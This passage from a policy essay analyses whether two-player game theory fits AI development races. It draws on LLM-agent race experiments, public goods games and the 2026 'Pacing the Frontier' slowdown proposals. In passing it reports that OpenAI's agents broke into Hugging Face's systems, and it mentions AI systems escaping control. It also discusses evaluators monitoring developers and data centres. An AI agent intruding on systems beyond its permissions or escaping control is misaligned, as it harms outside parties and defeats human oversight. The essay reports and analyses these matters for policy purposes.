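Both rates rise when a fourth player is added and fall when a fifth is added, though the changes for GPT-5.4-nano are small. Pham and colleagues do not claim that group size caused these changes. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and choices within a race depend on one another, so the 6,120 choices provide much less evidence than the same number of independent choices would. The study had no matching two-player condition. Adding players also made the instructions longer and changed the payoffs.

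The payoffs change considerably. In each round, the players share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each safe player loses 1.

| Players | Each player's payoff per round if all are safe | Each player's payoff per round if all are unsafe | Share of the prize in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

With five players, everyone loses money in every round if all choose safely, and a player who breaks a tie raises its prize from 20 to 100, compared with 50 to 100 in the two-player game. Players could therefore be making more unsafe choices because of these incentives rather than because they have more rivals. A real race may well combine more rivals with stronger incentives to be unsafe, as the contest model does, but an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

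Race position had no consistent effect either. When GPT-5-nano had no instructions about its character, it chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe choices move a player into the lead, so the leaders may be the players that had already taken more risks.

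The description of the executive mattered much more than position. Across the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A game model assumes that each player has one set of preferences, but whoever writes the prompt can largely determine these agents' apparent preferences with a few words.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this with 685 test answers, but for a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

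| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model can thus state the rules correctly and still fail to track who is ahead. Showing the model the results of calculations raised its overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%. Neither GPT-5-nano nor GPT-5.4-nano took the test, so these figures don't measure how well those two models followed the race. But the results mean that a sensible-looking series of choices is poor evidence of strategic reasoning, especially in larger groups, where there is more to track.

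### Language models in public goods games

Public goods games are simpler than races and test free riding more directly. Pham and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Huynh and colleagues that added a three-player public goods game to earlier two-player tests of language models. Also in 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game, based on experiments with people, in which the models could choose between groups with and without rewards and penalties. Some models built up high contributions and sustained them, while others cooperated less over time. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had particular trouble cooperating, and some ordinary language models did much better.

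One possible explanation is that a model that reasons more carefully is better at finding the dominant action, which is to contribute nothing. But the o1 models are now old, and a difference between models in one game doesn't show how group size affects any of them.

Researchers could measure that effect with the design Isaac and Walker used with students, which kept the return on each contribution the same in groups of 4 and 10. They could then repeat the test with the total value of a contribution held constant, since the two methods can give different answers. With language models, they would also need to check that the agents can still follow the game in the larger groups. They would need to include groups that mix models from different developers as well, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and ten copies may behave more like one player than ten.

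## Which two-player conclusions hold with many players

A model's purpose determines whether it matters that the model has two players when the world has many. A model meant to predict what developers will do needs roughly the right players, options and payoffs. The race models fall well short of that because nobody has measured their payoffs. Prediction is hard even in a laboratory where the experimenter sets every payoff. In public goods experiments, people gave money when theory predicted they would give nothing.

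A model can also show that an outcome is possible. Schelling's best-known example is a checkerboard with two kinds of coin, each standing for a household that wants only a modest share of its neighbours to be like itself. When he moved the coins that had too few similar neighbours, the two kinds still ended up in separate districts. This refutes the claim that only strong preferences could segregate a city, though it doesn't prove that mild ones segregated any actual city. The prisoner's dilemma likewise refutes the claim that sensible actors will always reach an outcome they all prefer. One example is enough to refute a claim that something always happens, however few players the example has. But no single example can establish that an AI race is unavoidable, because that is a claim about what always happens.

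Finally, a model can help identify which facts matter. The RAND model turns a vague dispute about racing into the question of whether the shared loss exceeds the gain from accelerating alone. Schelling also used models this way, but he wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that without evidence nobody can deduce which tacit understandings players will reach, any more than one can prove by logic that a joke is funny.

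The economist Ariel Rubinstein is more sceptical. He compares models to fables, which leave out most of the world to make one point and aren't judged on whether their events happened. He thinks a good model can change how people think, but doubts that it can provide forecasts or advice. Most people use the prisoner's dilemma much as they would a fable. The problem is that people choose the model that fits what they already expect or hope for, such as the prisoner's dilemma if they expect cheating or the stag hunt if they hope for an agreement. If the real situation is a stag hunt, this choice could even affect the outcome, because a player who has learned to expect defection should defect.

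### Breaking a large problem into pairs

The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in 1986 that cooperation between states gets harder as their number grows, because common interests are harder to identify, defections are harder to detect and defectors are harder to punish. He suggested breaking large negotiations into bilateral or regional ones, though he acknowledged that smaller deals usually bring smaller gains.

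Deals between pairs sometimes bring no gain. The ten developers in the earlier example can form 45 pairs, and every pair would be right to refuse a deal that left both members with −0.5, even though a deal among all ten would give each developer 7.5.

Oye's advice works much better when each pair of actors can make a separate deal. Suppose pairs of developers exchange reports of attacks on their systems, and each exchange is worth 0.2 to each side. A developer with nine partners gains 1.8. If one partner stops sharing, the developer loses 0.2 and keeps the other eight deals. Developers can't split the pace of development into separate deals in this way.

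### Six questions for a two-player argument

Before applying a two-player conclusion to a larger group, it helps to ask the following.

1. Who can change the outcome alone? An actor that can release a dangerous model or block a treaty belongs in the model, however small it is.
2. Can each player bind its members? If a government cannot restrain its developers, the developers are players too.
3. How do the actions combine? A third developer's caution may add to that of the other two, make no difference, or be what makes theirs worthwhile.
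4. Can the others see a defection, and can they punish only the defector? With two players the second part is automatic.
5. Can some of the players gain by agreeing among themselves? If so, the effect on everyone else needs checking.
6. Does the conclusion survive a third player? This need not be another rival. It could be a customer, a regulator or an inspector.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

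The slowdown proposals of 2026 are a good case for these questions because they involve several companies and at least two governments, and many people discussed them as a two-player game. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

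On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. First, developers would admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with employee-like access who would check whether each company kept its safety commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others.

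Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

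Later that month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks about advanced AI. Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed US legislation to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit both the overall pace of frontier development and how fast AI systems improve their successors. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which he said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

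### What the prisoner's dilemma explains

Two days after the July letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any company or country that slowed down alone risked defeat. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) soon repeated the comparison in a headline. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, in the Straits Times, compared the race to an arms race in which nobody wants to ease up first.

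This reading explains why people can sincerely call for a slowdown while they keep accelerating, and why precedents set by scientists may not apply to companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference on DNA research with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

But Axios's description makes only two claims about payoffs: slowing down together is better than racing (*R* > *P*), and slowing down alone is worse than racing (*P* > *S*). Both are also true of a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would also rather accelerate while the others slow down than slow down with them (*T* > *R*), and neither the letter nor Axios provides evidence of that preference. The signatures don't show which game this is, because a developer that planned to cheat would also want its rivals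 to slow down. The difference matters for policy because assurance may be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit a simple prisoner's dilemma very well. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic and Meta each delayed a model. None of the three waited for a treaty. A likely reason is that a model its owner can't control is bad for the owner too, so some caution is in the owner's interest. Zuckerberg's position amounts to saying that this much caution is enough. The July letter implies that it isn't, because a developer deciding alone ignores the danger to everyone else. A table with only two actions, restraint and acceleration, can't represent this disagreement, because it can't include a developer that would delay by six weeks alone but by a year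 if others did the same.

Amodei offers another reason for acting alone. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice when those recruits tell them so. In the ten-developer game, restraint leaves a developer 1.5 worse off than accelerating. If restraint also attracted staff worth 2 to the developer, it would become the dominant action, and no agreement would be necessary. This can work for practices that recruits notice and that put the developer at little disadvantage, but it is much less likely to work for a long delay, which could make a developer lose its lead.

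### Players missing from the table

Companies and countries are playing at least two different games, though Axios mentions them in the same sentence as if they were playing one. Governments can make rules for the companies competing inside their countries, but no authority can make rules for the governments. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective approach because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such a law would bind all of these companies, just as the league rule that Schelling's hockey players wanted would have bound all players.

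For now, the United States is not a single player that has chosen to slow down. The president opposes slowing down, but the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate their pace in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). The letter's signatories do not speak for their companies either. According to a count that Mowshowitz cites, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed it. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of what those two companies want. xAI was notably absent.

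How much an agreement suffers when some developers stay out depends on how the developers' actions combine. Suppose four of the ten developers slow down. If each one's restraint makes everybody safer by 1, as in the earlier example, each of the four gains 4 and gives up 2.5. That leaves a net gain of 1.5 each, so the agreement is worthwhile without the other six. If a single careless developer can cause the whole disaster, the four give up 2.5 each and gain nothing. Much of the danger that worries Amodei comes from automated AI research at the frontier, where few companies can compete. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. An agreement between a few leaders could therefore be worthwhile at first.

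An agreement among only the leaders would not stay worthwhile for long if the followers kept going. If the leaders are six months ahead and halve their speed while the followers continue at full speed, the followers catch up after twelve months, at a level the leaders would otherwise have reached in six. The agreement has delayed that level by six months. Slowing down more doesn't help, because the followers then catch up sooner. In general, if the followers' speed does not change, the leaders can delay the frontier by at most the length of their lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so an agreement without the followers would achieve that only if the leaders were at least that far ahead.

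This is one reason Amodei wants to slow down and also maintain export controls on chips. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his wish to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The New Indian Express objects that the two goals conflict. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues and concludes that Amodei is describing the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races. It adds that in the model, the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, and cutting off its chips does not have this effect. The objection is sound if the aim is for China to slow down willingly. But chip controls could still slow China's progress, which would allow more time even without its agreement. The two-player model also leaves out the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Even with a lead over China, neither company has room to slow down unless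 something restrains both.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complicate this further. Axios notes that Chinese ones are closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any company's or government's control. A developer can't recall weights it has already published, so a later slowdown can't cover them. American companies and researchers also rely on open-weight models, so the split isn't simply between America and China. Willison (2026) reports that a letter defending these models appeared shortly before "Pacing the Frontier", without Anthropic's signature. Anthropic answered that it had never advocated banning open weights, but it called for a crackdown on "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers. If followers depend on distillation, they slow down when the leaders do, and a slowdown lasts longer than the calculation above suggests.

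### Checking who has slowed down

Embedded evaluators could make verification much easier among several developers. Ten developers would need 90 inspections if each had to inspect the other nine, but only ten if they all trusted one outside organisation to do it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, discusses a similar role for an auditor. It presents four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses to legal requirements, of a scheme in which developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities.

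Relying on one organisation means that its mistakes or biases affect everyone. The American Conservative argues that METR, a nonprofit that Amodei suggests as an evaluator, has indirect financial and family ties to Anthropic. Evaluators' access is another problem. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were doing good things but were not giving evaluators everything they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Rivals may disagree about whether giving only partial access counts as defection.

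Even with full access, evaluators would need to know what to measure. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express makes a similar point about treaties. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. A limit on the speed of self-improvement would therefore need inspectors inside both Chinese and American data centres, and talks between the two governments are far from that.

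The incident channel is more modest but may still be useful. It doesn't limit anyone's pace, so neither side loses anything if the other cheats, and it gives both governments some of the same evidence about how often systems escape control. China has reason to be suspicious of the rest of the plan. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, recommends emphasising what both countries stand to lose.

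### When the agreement might be a cartel

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can harm people outside the game. It sounds good because the payoff table shows outcomes only for the players. In the original story, the players are bank robbers, and the public would be better off if both confessed. Companies that agree to produce less and charge more also solve a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense.

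A slowdown could both lower the risk to the public and harm customers. Suppose an agreement between two developers is worth 1 to each of them, while their customers lose 3 because new products arrive later. If the public gains 5 from the lower risk, the net benefit is 4. If the public gains only 0.5, the net loss is 0.5. The developers' own payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't use a two-player table to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel.

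Such agreements may be illegal in the United States for this reason. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If that is its sole purpose, it is automatically illegal, and a safety justification is unlikely to change that. Courts would be more likely to accept joint safety research if each company still set its own timetable. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised the same problem after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause in June. Amodei acknowledges the problem and says companies would need government mediation or an exemption.

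Government involvement would deal with the legal problem but would not remove every suspicion about motives. The American Conservative argues that regulation would favour established companies over newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company decide how to slow it down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June proposal.

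A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, so these motives do not show that a slowdown is a bad idea. They do matter when choosing which kind of slowdown to adopt. A freeze at present levels would protect the leaders, while a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most newcomers. An authority that answers to the public is more likely than the leaders to weigh these options fairly, though the leaders will lobby it.

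### Advice that holds for any number of players

Verification is still good advice with more players. It often matters more, because a stag hunt that needs everyone requires more confidence in each player as the group grows. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection doesn't remove the temptation to accelerate, but penalties can't work without inspection. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, teams that know each other's capabilities can end up taking greater risks. Evaluators should therefore report whether a developer has kept its promises without revealing how close it is to winning.

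Reducing the reward for being first also helps with any number of rivals. In the RAND model, the gain from accelerating alone is proportional to the difference in payoff between winning and losing. Halving this difference, from 8 to 4, lowers the gain from 2 to 1 with two countries and from about 1.2 to 0.6 with ten. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins increases the perceived reward for anyone who believes it. Safety research is an exception. When a single developer can find a method that protects everyone, a reward for finding it first may benefit the whole group.

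Shared estimates of the risk matter more as the group grows because, as in the unilateralist's curse, one player who underestimates the danger is enough to cause trouble. But agreement helps only if the estimate is roughly right, since a group that wrongly agrees the danger is small will race without concern. Developers and governments should share their evidence as well as their conclusions, so that others can find the mistakes.

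### Advice that needs conditions

"Slow down if they slow down, and speed up if they don't" is good advice for two patient players who can see each other's moves. In a group, it works only if everyone can tell who defected, players punish the defector specifically and forgive occasional mistakes, and nobody expects to win the race before the punishment hurts them. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a small example of reciprocity. But providing evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay, so the promise is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a delay too.

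A deal between two parties is enough if the two make a worthwhile group on their own or can bring the others along. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thinks a slowdown could start with just the United States and China because other countries would follow them. This is plausible as long as nobody else can reach the frontier and both governments can restrain their own developers. Otherwise, the deal could fail even if both governments kept their word. When two parties are too few, an assurance contract is safer than a series of separate deals.

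### Whether adding parties always hurts

Adding parties to a negotiation can help, although each additional player is another one to persuade and watch, which is the reason for the advice to keep negotiations small. In the developer example, a deal becomes worthwhile only when a third developer joins. A larger group can also make a government less worried that one partner will gain more than it does. Some of the added parties may not be rivals. A trusted evaluator reduces the number of inspections, and a regulator can enforce a promise that the developers could not enforce themselves.

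Adding a party hurts when it can cause the disaster alone or block an agreement by refusing to sign. A country with no frontier developers might supply inspectors or help enforce a chip embargo without adding a team to the race, but if it built its own frontier laboratory, the existing developers would have one more rival.
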